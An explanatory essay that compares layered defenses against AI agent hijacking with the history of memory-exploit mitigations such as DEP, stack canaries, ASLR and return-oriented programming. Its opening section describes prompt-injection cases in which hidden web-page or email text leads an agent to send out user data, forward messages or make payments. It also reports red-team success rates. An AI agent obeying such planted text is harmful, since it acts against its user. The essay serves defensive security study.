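# Layered defenses against AI agent hijacking and the record of exploit mitigations

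## Agent hijacking, exploit mitigations and the cost of an attack

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, largely on its own. In agent hijacking, content that the agent reads while working for its user makes it act for an attacker. Attackers usually do this through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will process. Developers have responded with filters, classifiers and special training. Each stops some attacks and misses others, so developers combine them in layers.

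Software security has used defenses of this sort for longer. For decades, attackers have exploited programs that mishandle memory. From the late 1990s on, compiler and operating system makers added protections that leave these bugs in place but make them harder to exploit. Four of these exploit mitigations have a long public record: data execution prevention (DEP), stack canaries, address space layout randomization (ASLR) and control-flow integrity (CFI). Attackers found ways around all four, so whether the mitigations were worth having depends on how much effort the bypasses took. The same question now applies to defenses for agents.

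### From a web page to a tool call

*AI Security Lecture 4* (Popa, 2026), from a Berkeley computer security course, gives one of the simplest examples of agent hijacking. A user asks an agent to summarize a web page. The agent calls its browser tool, which returns the page's text, and the software around the model adds that text to the model's input, along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The page looks ordinary on screen, but its author has hidden instructions in it for any agent reading it to send the user's private data to an outside address.

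If the model treats the passage as part of the page, the user gets only a summary. If it treats the passage as an instruction, it outputs a request to call a tool that can send data out, and the surrounding software executes that request with the user's permissions, as it would any other. The attacker has never directly accessed the user's computer or account. The user may also get the summary, and so have no reason to investigate.

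Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Text on a web page that was invisible to a human visitor steered the chatbot once the user had opened the page beside it. In a mock email assistant, a planted message got the model to forward that message to the user's contacts. Bing Chat's filter stopped certain prompts when a user typed them but missed the same kind of prompt in a retrieved page. But instructions planted in code comments lost much of their effect on a code-completion tool when the comments were part of a larger program. The demonstrations did not include success rates, but they established that such attacks were possible.

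The term "agent hijacking" comes from the US government. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first released in January 2025, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take "unintended, harmful actions". A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) also uses the term. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

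Planted instructions have also appeared outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Greshake and colleagues attributed models' vulnerability to these attacks to the blurring of data and instructions, which reach the model as one stream of text. David C made the point more strongly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can label the untrusted text and train the model to give instructions priority, but in his view this imposes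 a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel reached the same conclusion in June 2026. Fogel added that the stakes had risen, because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions.

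### Overwriting a return address

Memory corruption starts from a similar confusion. When a program calls a function, it sets aside memory for the function's working data and saves the return address nearby. The return address is the place in the program where execution should resume when the function ends. Suppose the function copies a name typed by a user into a buffer, a reserved space, of 64 bytes, and the programmer forgot to check the length. A name of 100 bytes runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next in memory, which can include the return address. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the altered address. Random letters usually cause a crash, but an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can control what the program does next.

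The course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explain that two old design decisions make this possible. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, leave every length check to the programmer.

Agent hijacking resembles these exploits because in both cases input meant only as data ends up directing the system. David C explains where the similarity ends. A processor treats instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them, and some recent processors do so by tagging memory by purpose. A language model has no such boundary to enforce. The history of exploit mitigations can therefore show how attackers respond to partial defenses, but it is weak evidence that agent hijacking will one day be fully fixed.

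What would a full repair of memory corruption look like? Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defenses, break the usual attack into six steps:

1. The attacker makes a pointer (a stored memory address) invalid, for instance by pushing it past the end of a buffer.
2. The program uses that pointer to read or write.
3. The write changes an address that the program will later jump to.
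4. The new value has to be the correct address of something useful to the attacker.
5. The program loads that address and jumps.
6. The attacker's chosen code runs.

Complete memory safety stops the attack within the first two steps, and also stops every other attack that depends on corrupting memory. But adding it to existing programs slows them down considerably. One system in the survey keeps every pointer within its bounds, with an average slowdown of 67%. Protections that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted.

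Exploit mitigations interfere with a later step. ASLR makes the correct address in step 4 hard to know, CFI checks the jump in step 5, and DEP blocks injected code from running in step 6. The bug is still there, so an attacker can often still crash the program, and may find a path that avoids the blocked step. Microsoft's *Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2011) points out that a mitigation generally does not depend on any single flaw, so it offers some protection against flaws that nobody has found or patched yet. The aim it gives is to make exploitation "difficult and costly", not impossible.

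### What an attack costs

Johnson and Miller (2012), two Microsoft engineers presenting the defenses of Windows 8, wrote the attacker's calculation as a subtraction:

attacker's return = (gains per use × opportunities to use) − (cost to acquire the flaw + cost to turn it into a weapon)

For comparing defenses it helps to split the cost differently, into the first working attack and each later use. Let D be the cost of developing the attack and using it once, and R the cost of using it on each further target. Then n targets cost

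C(n) = D + (n − 1) × R

and as n grows, the average cost per target approaches R.

The split matters because the better defense depends on how many targets the attacker has. Suppose D, the one-time work, is 500 hours and R, the work repeated for each target, is one hour. Attacking a thousand targets then takes about 1.5 hours per target. Doubling D raises that to only 2 hours, while raising R to ten hours raises it to about 10.5. Against a spy service with a single target, doubling D is the better defense, because D is nearly all of the attacker's work.

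Besides hours of work, attackers need money and access to something they can practice on, and they risk exposure. Microsoft (2013) counted that risk among the benefits of its mitigations, because an unreliable exploit is more likely to be noticed and reported. Attacks on agents could carry a similar risk. David C expects attackers to need several tries before an injection works, and he advises defenders to log failed tool calls to catch attackers at that stage. Without such logs, a failed injection may leave behind only a normal summary of a web page.

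One attacker's development work can also reduce D for others. The Microsoft white paper quoted in iTnews' *Security bleak for ageing Windows, IE* argues that mitigations take generic tools away from attackers, who must then develop new techniques that "may or may not be applicable to other vulnerabilities". If a new technique does carry over, and its inventor publishes or sells it, the next attacker skips most of D. D is already low for agent hijacking, since Greshake and colleagues judged that prompt injection takes less skill and money than the earlier attacks on language models to which they compared it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are now developing tools for it. These tools could begin to lower D further, but their existence does not establish that they work against well-defended agents.

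### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A static attack is written without regard to the defense it is tested against, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to that defense. Results from the two can differ so much that a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind the testers used.

CAISI's experiment shows the gap. Its staff tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model, developing them on one set of tasks and measuring them on another. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the simulated office also worked in the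 travel, banking and chat settings, so R was low as well. The model is two years old and the percentages are out of date, but the defense had looked strong because nobody had yet written attacks specifically for it, and the same could happen with any model.

Repeating an attack also raises its chance of success. CAISI's attacks on five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The chances therefore differed widely between tasks, with attacks succeeding easily on some and failing on most or all tries on others.

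Larger tests have followed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) analyzes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually could not, but they had to conceal the attack as well as carry it out. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, and the latest round listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was in August 2026.

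### Lasting cost and circumvention

Once attackers have had time to study a defense, it may still make each attack take more time, skill or luck than before, even for people who know exactly how it works. Or someone may find a route that no longer needs the blocked step. Once that route is known and shared, attacks become easier again, perhaps almost as easy as they were before the defense. Attacks may be difficult in the first year after release in either case, so only later evidence can distinguish the two.

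Both can also be partly true of the same defense. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* calls the combination very effective at breaking the exploits then in common use, but adds that attackers can bypass both in some circumstances. A defense may stop attackers who rely on ready-made tools but only delay a specialist. It may also raise D permanently without changing R.

The competition data suggest that the last pattern may also hold for agents. Few attacks succeeded against the most robust models, but those that did also worked on other models at rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that some families of attack carried over between scenarios as well as between models. Breaking a robust model therefore seems to take far more effort than reusing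 the successful attack. A single competition cannot show how long reuse stays easy after developers have seen the attack.

### Secrets and judgments

Szekeres and colleagues divide memory defenses into deterministic ones, which enforce a fixed rule, and probabilistic ones, which rely on randomness and secrets and so always leave the attacker some chance. DEP and CFI are deterministic. ASLR and stack canaries are probabilistic, since ASLR hides the addresses an attacker needs and a canary is a random value the attacker would have to reproduce. Agent defenses such as injection detectors and instruction-hierarchy training are also probabilistic, but they rely on a trained model rather than a secret. The model has to judge whether a text is hostile or whose instructions to follow, and it is sometimes wrong.

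The difference affects both D and R. A blind guess at a secret of k random bits has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits. The defender can calculate these odds before any attack, and the attacker's skill does not improve them. Leaking the secret defeats the protection, but only where that secret applies. The next computer has a different secret, so the attacker must leak or guess again, though the same method of leaking can be reused.

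A model's judgment has no such random number to redraw. Its error rate depends on the text written by the attacker, who can keep rewriting it until the model gets it wrong. David C warns against blocking known phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A text that works once has a fair chance of working on every other copy of the same model, at least until the developer retrains it. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack's success depends partly on luck, but an attacker who can easily retry benefits from that variation. The success rate that testers report for such a defense therefore describes only the attacks they tried. Unlike the 1 in 65,536 figure, it doesn't limit how often a better attack would succeed.

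## Data execution prevention and the reuse of existing code

DEP lets a program write to a region of memory or run it as code, but not both. Security papers often call this rule W^X, short for "write xor execute". The operating system applies it to each page, a small, fixed-size block of memory. Each page has an entry in a table, and one bit of that entry sets whether the processor may run instructions from the page. If a program jumps to a page without that permission, the processor raises an error and the operating system normally shuts the program down.

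Shacham explains in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) that an attacker who exploits an overflow must first take control of where the program goes next, and then make it do something useful to the attacker. In the classic attack, a single input does both. It contains a short piece of machine code, and it changes the return address so that the processor jumps to that code. With DEP, the overflow and the jump still happen, but the processor lands on a page that holds data, and the program crashes before it runs any of the attacker's instructions.

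Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the Windows update that introduced DEP, conceded that crashing a program is hardly ideal for the user. They reasoned that malicious code could easily do more harm by damaging the system and spreading to others.

### From Multics to Windows XP

The idea of blocking the execution of data is decades older than DEP. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, look back at Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965 whose hardware could do this. They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems. They partly credit its programming language, PL/I, which kept track of the maximum length of each string, but they call the execute permission the most important of the hardware features that helped.

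The x86 processors in ordinary PCs long had no such permission for individual pages, so a program could run any page it could read. Designers had to imitate it in software. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's timeline *W^X*, Casper Dik made the stack non-executable on the Solaris operating system in January 1997. The stack holds return addresses and functions' working data. A security researcher who writes as Solar Designer published a similar patch for Linux that April. In October 2000 the Linux security project PaX released a version that covered all data pages, although Polychronakis (2023) notes in *Exploit Mitigations* that the workaround slowed programs significantly.

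OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted the rule in May 2003 for four processor families that supported it in hardware. In the release announcement, *OpenBSD 3.3 released*, Miller (2003) promised that an attacker would be "unable to write code anywhere in memory where it can be executed". Support for PCs followed in November. By then AMD and Intel were adding an execute permission to their processors, and in August 2004 Microsoft brought DEP to a mass market with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Microsoft states that every Windows release since then has included it.

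By default, DEP in Windows covered only Windows' own system files and applications that opted in, so an attacker who found a flaw in any other program did not need to bypass it. The hardware check also needed a recent processor. Microsoft was cautious because some device drivers did not work in the processor mode that DEP required, and some computers in its tests failed to start. But the opt-in arrangement lasted a long time. TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010) quotes the security company Secunia's finding that many application developers had still overlooked DEP six years after its introduction. The extra step needed on Windows XP had confused almost all of them.

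### Calling a function that is already in memory

DEP stops attackers from running code they inject, but every program already has executable code in memory. Nearly every Unix program, for example, loads libc, the standard C library, which contains functions for tasks such as opening files and starting other programs. In a return-into-libc attack, the attacker changes the return address to the address of one of these functions and supplies the values it will work on. The attacker's input contains only addresses and other data, and the processor runs only library code, which DEP allows.

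Solar Designer, who wrote the Linux patch, described this weakness himself in *Non-executable stack patch* (1997). He wrote on 6 June, less than two months after the patch first appeared, that return-into-libc was probably the best way around it. On 10 August he published a working exploit and a fix in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, seven years before Microsoft shipped DEP.

He still thought the patch was worth using, because the attacker had to know the target's exact version of libc and even the version of the compiler that had built it. Someone with an account on the computer could look this up, but a remote attacker had to guess, and a wrong guess crashed the program. A server that restarted automatically gave the attacker more tries. But in the case of a web page that attacks its visitors' browsers, he asked how many times a visitor would return after the page had crashed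 the browser.

Early in 1998, after another researcher published a way to defeat the patch, Solar Designer replied in *Defeating Solar Designer non-executable stack patch*. He agreed that the patch could be bypassed but argued that it was still worth using, because such exploits took longer to apply to any particular system and administrators therefore had a better chance of noticing the attack in time. In the terms used earlier, he expected the patch to raise both R, the effort required for each further target, and the risk of exposure. His argument was plausible, but he offered no measurements to support it.

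Shacham gives two reasons why so many vendors went on to build a defense with a known bypass. Return-into-libc seemed weaker than injected code, because an attacker could call one function after another but could not branch or loop as a normal program does. The library's maintainers could also remove any functions that proved especially useful to attackers.

PaX's designers also made an argument that applies to any layered defense. They sorted attacks into those that introduce new code, those that run existing code out of its intended order, and those that run it in the intended order on data of the attacker's choosing. Critics had dismissed non-executable memory because attackers could still reuse existing code. The designers replied that the same reasoning would rule out a defense against code reuse, because attackers could still inject code, and systems would end up with neither defense.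 Together, the two would cover both routes. The argument is sound, but it depends on the second defense existing. When the designers wrote this, their own protection against running existing code out of order was still a plan, though they already had ASLR, which makes the addresses such attacks rely on hard to guess.

### Arbitrary computation from fragments

Shacham's 2007 paper removed both reasons for thinking code reuse was weak. His attack uses fragments of existing code, often only two or three instructions long, that each end in a return instruction, and it calls no functions. A return makes the processor take the next address from the stack and jump there. An attacker who controls the stack can therefore fill it with the fragments' addresses and make them run one after another. Shacham named the technique return-oriented programming (ROP) and used the term "gadget" for a group of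 fragments that does one simple job, such as adding two numbers.

Many of the fragments are accidents of how x86 instructions are encoded. The instructions vary in length, and the processor can start reading at any byte, including one in the middle of an intended instruction. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "dress" inside "address". In the library code he examined, the byte that encodes the usual return instruction occurred 5,483 times, but only 3,429 of these were return instructions that the compiler had put there. To remove the rest, maintainers would have had to change how the compiler generates code, not just delete a few dangerous functions, and Shacham expected that even this would leave enough usable code for an attack.

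Shacham demonstrated this on one library, version 2.3.5 of the GNU C library as distributed with the Linux system Fedora Core 4. A search program found thousands of usable fragments, and he selected by hand enough of them to read and write memory, do arithmetic and logic, branch, loop and call the operating system. These operations suffice for any computation, a property known as Turing completeness. He also showed a complete attack on a small, deliberately flawed program that loaded the library at a fixed address known in advance.

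Shacham's broader thesis, that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments, was a conjecture. He reported only that a first look at Microsoft's C library seemed promising.

### More processors, then tools

Later work supported the conjecture and went beyond x86. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, the full paper that replaced Shacham's, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues also built a Turing-complete set of gadgets on SPARC, a processor whose instructions all have the same length and so cannot overlap by accident. The peculiarities of x86 made the attack more convenient but were not necessary for it. By 2011, other researchers had extended the attack to four more processor families.

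Some defenders tried to detect the attack by its heavy use of return instructions. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues then built Turing-complete sets of gadgets from other instructions that have the same effect as returns, on both x86 and the ARM processors common in phones. Attackers could therefore avoid the return instructions that the detectors looked for.

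Roemer and colleagues then wrote a programming language for these attacks and a compiler that translated it into gadgets, so users no longer had to pick fragments by hand. Between 2009 and 2011, several groups partly automated the search for gadgets, and a commercial product, Immunity Debugger, added support for the technique. These tools each reduced D, the cost of developing a first working attack, for people who had not invented the method.

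Roemer and colleagues avoid claiming too much credit for real attacks. They list a decade of earlier work on code reuse: Solar Designer's exploit, Tim Newsham's use of short code fragments in 1997, John McDonald's chained function calls in 1999 and Sebastian Krahmer's more systematic use of fragments in 2005. They explain that on most systems attackers never needed to perform arbitrary computation with existing code. A program can call the operating system to change the permissions on its own memory, so a short stretch of reused code can make the attacker's data executable, and ordinary injected code can do everything else, as McDonald had shown. They think arbitrary computation with existing code matters in practice only where a program cannot change these permissions, and they give a voting machine and the iPhone as examples.

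In 2023, Polychronakis' lecture still described the two-stage version as typical, though he also mentioned an exploit against Adobe Reader XI, found in real use, that consisted entirely of reused code. Shacham's proof therefore changed defenders' expectations more than it changed the average exploit. After 2007, they could no longer reasonably expect to make code reuse harmless by removing code from the library.

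### What the rule still prevented

The processor enforces DEP correctly throughout an attack that uses only existing code, because every instruction comes from a page that has permission to run. Roemer and colleagues argue that the mistake was to assume that keeping out malicious code would also keep out malicious behavior. Attackers could produce that behavior with the program's own code, much as an attack on an agent can consist entirely of actions the agent is allowed to take.

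The two-stage attack differs slightly because it ends with the attacker's own code running. The processor still never executes a page marked as data, because the attacker first gets the mark changed, using a power that the operating system gives the program. Some vendors removed that power. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland* dates PaX's ban on making data pages executable to November 2000, a month after PaX's first release. OpenBSD tightened its default in May 2016, and Microsoft added a comparable protection to Windows in February 2017. Where such a ban applies, an attacker may have to build the whole attack from existing code, and there Shacham's result matters in practice. The stricter rule took sixteen years to get from PaX to Windows, even though McDonald had published the reason for it before PaX existed.

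### Compilers that write code as they run

Just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which web browsers use to speed up the scripts on a page, have to break the separation between data and code. They translate a script into machine code while the program is running, write that code into memory, and then run it.

Designers made exceptions for programs that generate code as they run. PaX lets users relax its restrictions for individual programs, but its documentation warns that PaX then cannot guarantee which attacks will fail against them. Windows XP required such programs to request executable memory explicitly, and Andersen and Abella recommended that they give up write access once the code was finished. These exceptions are a problem in browsers, which run scripts written by strangers. In 2010 the researcher Dion Blazakis showed that an attacker could write a script that made the JIT compiler produce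 attack code in memory that was legitimately executable.

Current systems narrow the exception. Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time*, a guide for browser developers, describes memory that switches between writable and executable but is never both at once. Developers must declare that their app needs this ability. Apple tells them to build the switching step into the compiler's code, because a separate function for it would give attackers a general way to run code of their choosing. Apple says the protection applies to all apps on Macs with Apple processors.

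### Knowing where the code is

DEP ended the simplest form of the attack in the programs it covered. Attackers could no longer send their own machine code and jump straight to it. They had to start with existing code, so they had to know where it was in memory.

The older attack also needed an address, that of the attacker's own input. Code reuse needs the exact positions of particular functions or fragments, which change between library versions. This could raise R considerably when targets had different versions, as Solar Designer expected. But if thousands of computers load the same version at the same address, an attacker can work out the positions once, on their own computer, and use them on all of them. Polychronakis calls such attacks trivial to construct when addresses are predictable, and concludes that DEP depends heavily on ASLR.

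Roemer and colleagues argue that if ASLR is effective, it makes no difference whether DEP is present, because injected code and reused code both require addresses that the attacker does not have. This holds only while the addresses stay secret. Once an attacker learns where a library is, DEP still determines whether they can run injected code immediately or have to assemble a first stage from the library. When reports of DEP bypasses circulated in January 2010, Microsoft likewise pointed to ASLR in *Reports of DEP being bypassed* (2010), because it makes return-into-libc attacks unreliable.

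## Stack canaries and address randomization, which rest on a secret number

ASLR hides the addresses that code reuse depends on. Stack canaries, introduced three years earlier, catch an overflow before the program uses the damaged return address. They interrupt the attack at different points, but both rely on a random number that the computer generates and the attacker does not know. An attacker can get past either defense by guessing the number or learning it.

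### A random value beside the return address

Cowan, Pu and colleagues, in *StackGuard* (1998), described a modified C compiler that adds canaries to the programs it compiles. The name comes from the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of bad air. A protected program works like this:

1. When the program starts, it picks random values and keeps them in memory.
2. When it calls a function, it writes one of these values, the canary, onto the stack between the function's working data and the return address.
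3. Just before the function ends, the program compares the canary on the stack with the stored copy.
4. If the two match, the function returns normally. If they differ, the program shuts down without using the return address.

In the earlier example of a 100-byte name in a 64-byte buffer, the overflow would damage the canary before it reached the return address, and the program would stop. But an attacker who knows the canary's value can write it back in the right place, and the check will pass.

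The check also works only if the attacker has to write through memory in order. Cowan and colleagues noted that a flaw might let an attacker skip over the canary, though they expected this to be rare. A canary also guards only the return address, so an overflow that changes something else, such as another stored address that the program will later jump to, may never touch the canary.

This limit showed up in their own tests. They ran working exploits for eight programs, unchanged, against versions protected by StackGuard, and all eight failed. Two of the flaws had become public only after the compiler was finished, which is good evidence that the protection did not depend on knowing the flaw. But the exploits for two of the other programs, Perl and SuperProbe, had never targeted the return address. They failed only because the canaries had shifted the programs' data in memory. Adjusted versions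 succeeded, so adaptive attacks beat StackGuard in at least two of the eight cases.

Cowan (1997) wrote in a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list that StackGuard stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain but did not completely eliminate the problem. In the paper's abstract, he and his colleagues made a stronger claim that their results do not support, that StackGuard "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities".

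The canary adds seven instructions to each function call, so the slowdown depends on how much work a program does between calls. The GCC compiler used 6% more processor time with canaries, while a program that indexes source code took between 42% and 80% longer to finish. Later compilers reduced the slowdown by skipping functions that have little to overflow. Polychronakis describes a GCC option that protects only functions with an array larger than eight bytes. Microsoft added canaries to its own compiler in 2002 and used them in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which also introduced DEP. Programmers had to recompile their programs but not change them.

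### Random starting addresses

ASLR takes effect when the operating system loads a program. The PaX version, from 2001, divides memory into three areas: the program itself, the shared libraries and the stack. The system moves each whole area by its own random offset. The program still runs normally because the loading software fills in the new addresses. But an attacker who has worked out the addresses on their own computer has the wrong ones, and a jump to a wrong address usually crashes the program.

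PaX's designers wrote that certain attacks would now fail "with a quantifiable probability", provided no flaw in the program reveals where the randomized memory areas are.

On 32-bit PCs, PaX could randomize only part of each address. It moved libraries by whole pages, which fixed the last 12 bits of their addresses. It also left the first four bits unchanged so that programs could still find long unbroken stretches of free memory. The libraries therefore had 16 random bits, while the stack had 24. An attack that needed one address from each area had to guess both correctly at once, a total of 40 bits.

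### The arithmetic of guessing

A secret of n bits has 2^n possible values. How long it takes to guess depends on whether the secret changes after a wrong guess.

If the secret number stays the same between guesses, the attacker can rule out each wrong value. Every value is equally likely to be correct, so guessing an n-bit number takes (2^n + 1) / 2 tries on average, or about 32,768 for 16 bits.

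If the computer picks a new secret after every failure, crossing values off is useless. Each try has a 1 in 2^n chance, whatever came before, and the average is 2^n tries, or 65,536 for 16 bits. PaX's designers gave the chance of success within x tries for both cases:

fixed secret: x / 2^n

changing secret: 1 − (1 − 1/2^n)^x

After 32,768 tries, an attacker has a 50% chance of having guessed a fixed 16-bit secret and a 39% chance of having guessed a changing one. After 65,536 tries, the chances rise to 100% and 63%.

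Changing the secret therefore only doubles the average work of guessing it, as one extra bit would. Each further bit doubles the work again, so adding bits is a far better way to slow down guessing than changing the secret more often.

These averages apply to an attacker who targets one particular computer. An attacker who doesn't care which computer it is can make one guess against each of 65,536 computers and expect to take over about one, but the attacked program crashes on nearly all the others.

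### 216 seconds

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long 32-bit address randomization could withstand an attack. They attacked the Apache web server on a Linux computer that used both ASLR and non-executable memory. Their version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

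The researchers' method needed only a library address, so they had 16 bits to guess instead of 40. Apache also made the search easier because it handles visitors with child processes, which are copies of a parent process and share its memory layout. When a wrong guess crashed a child, the parent replaced it with another copy that had the same secret. The researchers concluded that this kind of randomization at most slowed the spread of worms slightly on 32-bit computers.

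Someone replied on the Dailydave mailing list that the conditions were unrealistically good for the attacker. The two computers appeared to be on a local network, where connections are perhaps a hundred times quicker than over the internet, and Apache accepted 150 connections at once, which other servers would not. This is a fair objection to the figure of 216 seconds, but an attack a hundred times slower would still finish in six hours, which is practical against an unmonitored server.

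Nearly every wrong guess causes a crash, so it matters a great deal whether anyone is watching. PaX's designers recommended pairing ASLR with software that detects crashes and reacts to them, although PaX included none. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem within 216 seconds, and software that shut the server down would let anyone take a website offline by causing crashes. An attacker could also stay below the alarm threshold. If the alarm went off at ten crashes a minute, nine guesses a minute would still find a 16-bit secret in about two and a half days on average.

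Michael Cloppert took the opposite view in *Effective ASLR presentation* (2006). He calculated that a simple crash monitor could cut the attacker off after 17 guesses, in about half a second, leaving a chance of success of about 1 in 3,900. His calculation addresses the concern about slow administrators, but not the one about outages. With a strict monitor, an attacker who would have taken over the server can usually only knock it offline, which most operators would prefer.

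### What 64-bit addresses changed

Shacham and colleagues thought moving to 64-bit processors was the most promising solution. They expected these to leave at least 40 bits for randomization, and thought an attempt to guess that many bits would probably be noticed. The table applies the formulas above, with the last column based on 150 guesses per second, roughly the rate in their experiment.

| Unknown bits | Average tries, fixed secret | Average tries, changing secret | Average time, fixed secret |
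|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | under 4 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1.05 million | about 1 hour |
| 28 | 134 million | 268 million | about 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 116 years |

Real systems had fewer than 40 bits of randomness. Ten years later, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) put the figure in *Hacking Blind* at 28 bits for 64-bit Linux and only 16 for 64-bit Mac OS X. They still considered plain guessing impractical on 64-bit systems in general, and observed that most public exploits were for 32-bit systems only.

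ASLR remains weak on old 32-bit systems. In an advisory on Openwall (2024), the security company Qualys described an attack on OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. The attack relied on a chance coincidence of timing, which took about 10,000 tries, or three to four hours, to achieve. On the 32-bit Debian Linux system that Qualys tested, the attacker also had to guess the library's address, but could do so correctly half the time. ASLR therefore added only one bit of uncertainty and lengthened the attack to six to eight hours. According to Heise's *RegreSSHion*, the exploit worked only on 32-bit systems at the time.

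### One leaked address

A longer secret doesn't help against an attacker who can read it. PaX's designers raised this possibility in their design document, which PaX's file list dates to March 2003. They wrote that nobody yet knew how attackers might use flaws that only let them read memory. Programmers had not treated such flaws as a serious security problem, but these flaws became the main way around ASLR.

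ASLR moves each library as one block, so the distances between functions in a library never change. Anyone who learns the address of one function can work out the addresses of all the others in that library.

Researchers responded with fine-grained randomization, which also shuffles the pieces inside a library so that one leaked address reveals little about the rest. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) argued that this would fail if the attacker could use the same leak repeatedly. A script running in the victim's browser could then read the shuffled code and assemble a code-reuse attack from it, without the attacker knowing the layout in advance.

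They built such a system and timed it. The attack took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8, using a real flaw. No public exploit existed for Internet Explorer 10, so they planted flaws in their own browser plug-in. That attack took 15.4 seconds with a slow leak and 2.3 seconds with a fast one.

These browsers were not running shuffled code, because the shuffling tool broke the applications that the researchers tried it on. They tested shuffled code separately, on 52 Windows libraries that the tool had managed to alter, and found slightly more usable code fragments than in the originals. The evidence against fine-grained randomization is therefore part experiment and part argument, but the argument is strong, because an attacker who can read the code sees the result of the shuffling, however thorough it was.

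One remedy would be to move the code again before the attacker can use what they have read. Snow and colleagues cite a system that does this for operating system kernels. It slowed the computer by nearly 50% when it moved the code every second, and by over 10% when it moved it every five seconds. The 2013 survey of memory defenses found that protections that slow programs this much tend not to be widely adopted. Polychronakis mentions another remedy, which is to keep code in memory that the processor can run but programs cannot read. As of 2023, this was still mostly an academic project.

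### Servers that restart with the same secret

Bittau and colleagues found that attackers can learn the secret from some servers without a separate flaw that leaks it. The attacker guesses one part of the secret at a time and can tell whether the guess was right by whether the server crashes. If the server restarts with the same secret, each confirmed part stays valid while the attacker works on the next. This takes far fewer guesses than trying whole secrets, just as a four-dial lock with 10,000 settings would take at most 40 tries to open if it clicked whenever one dial was right.

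A 64-bit canary has about 18 quintillion possible values, but an attacker who can test it one byte at a time needs at most 2,048 tries. For ASLR on 64-bit Linux, Bittau and colleagues put the average at 640 tries when guessing byte by byte, compared with 134 million when guessing the whole number at once.

The researchers also showed that they could carry out such an attack without a copy of the program. Their tool took control of three servers running on 64-bit Linux, each in fewer than 4,000 requests and within 20 minutes. Two of these were nginx, a widely used web server, and a small server that a colleague had written without telling them how it worked. Both servers kept the same secret numbers after a crash.

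The third, the MySQL database, did generate new secrets each time it restarted. The attack still worked because the flaw bypassed the canary and MySQL's main program was loaded at a fixed address, which ASLR did not cover by default. Many programs lacked full randomization, so some of the addresses an attacker needed were not secret. Polychronakis cites a 2011 count in which only 66 of the 1,298 programs in a standard Linux directory had full randomization, and a 2010 survey in which 2 of 16 third-party Windows applications did.

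The attack works only on simple stack overflows, and it fails if the server randomizes its whole memory again after every crash. Bittau and colleagues therefore recommend applying ASLR to the entire program and choosing new secrets after each crash. Shacham and colleagues had found that new secrets add at most one bit, but that result applies to an attacker who guesses the whole number at once. If the attacker learns the number in parts, a new secret makes every confirmed part useless, and the average number of tries on 64-bit Linux rises from 640 back to 268 million. Shacham and colleagues had also noted that frequent changes could limit the damage from leaks.

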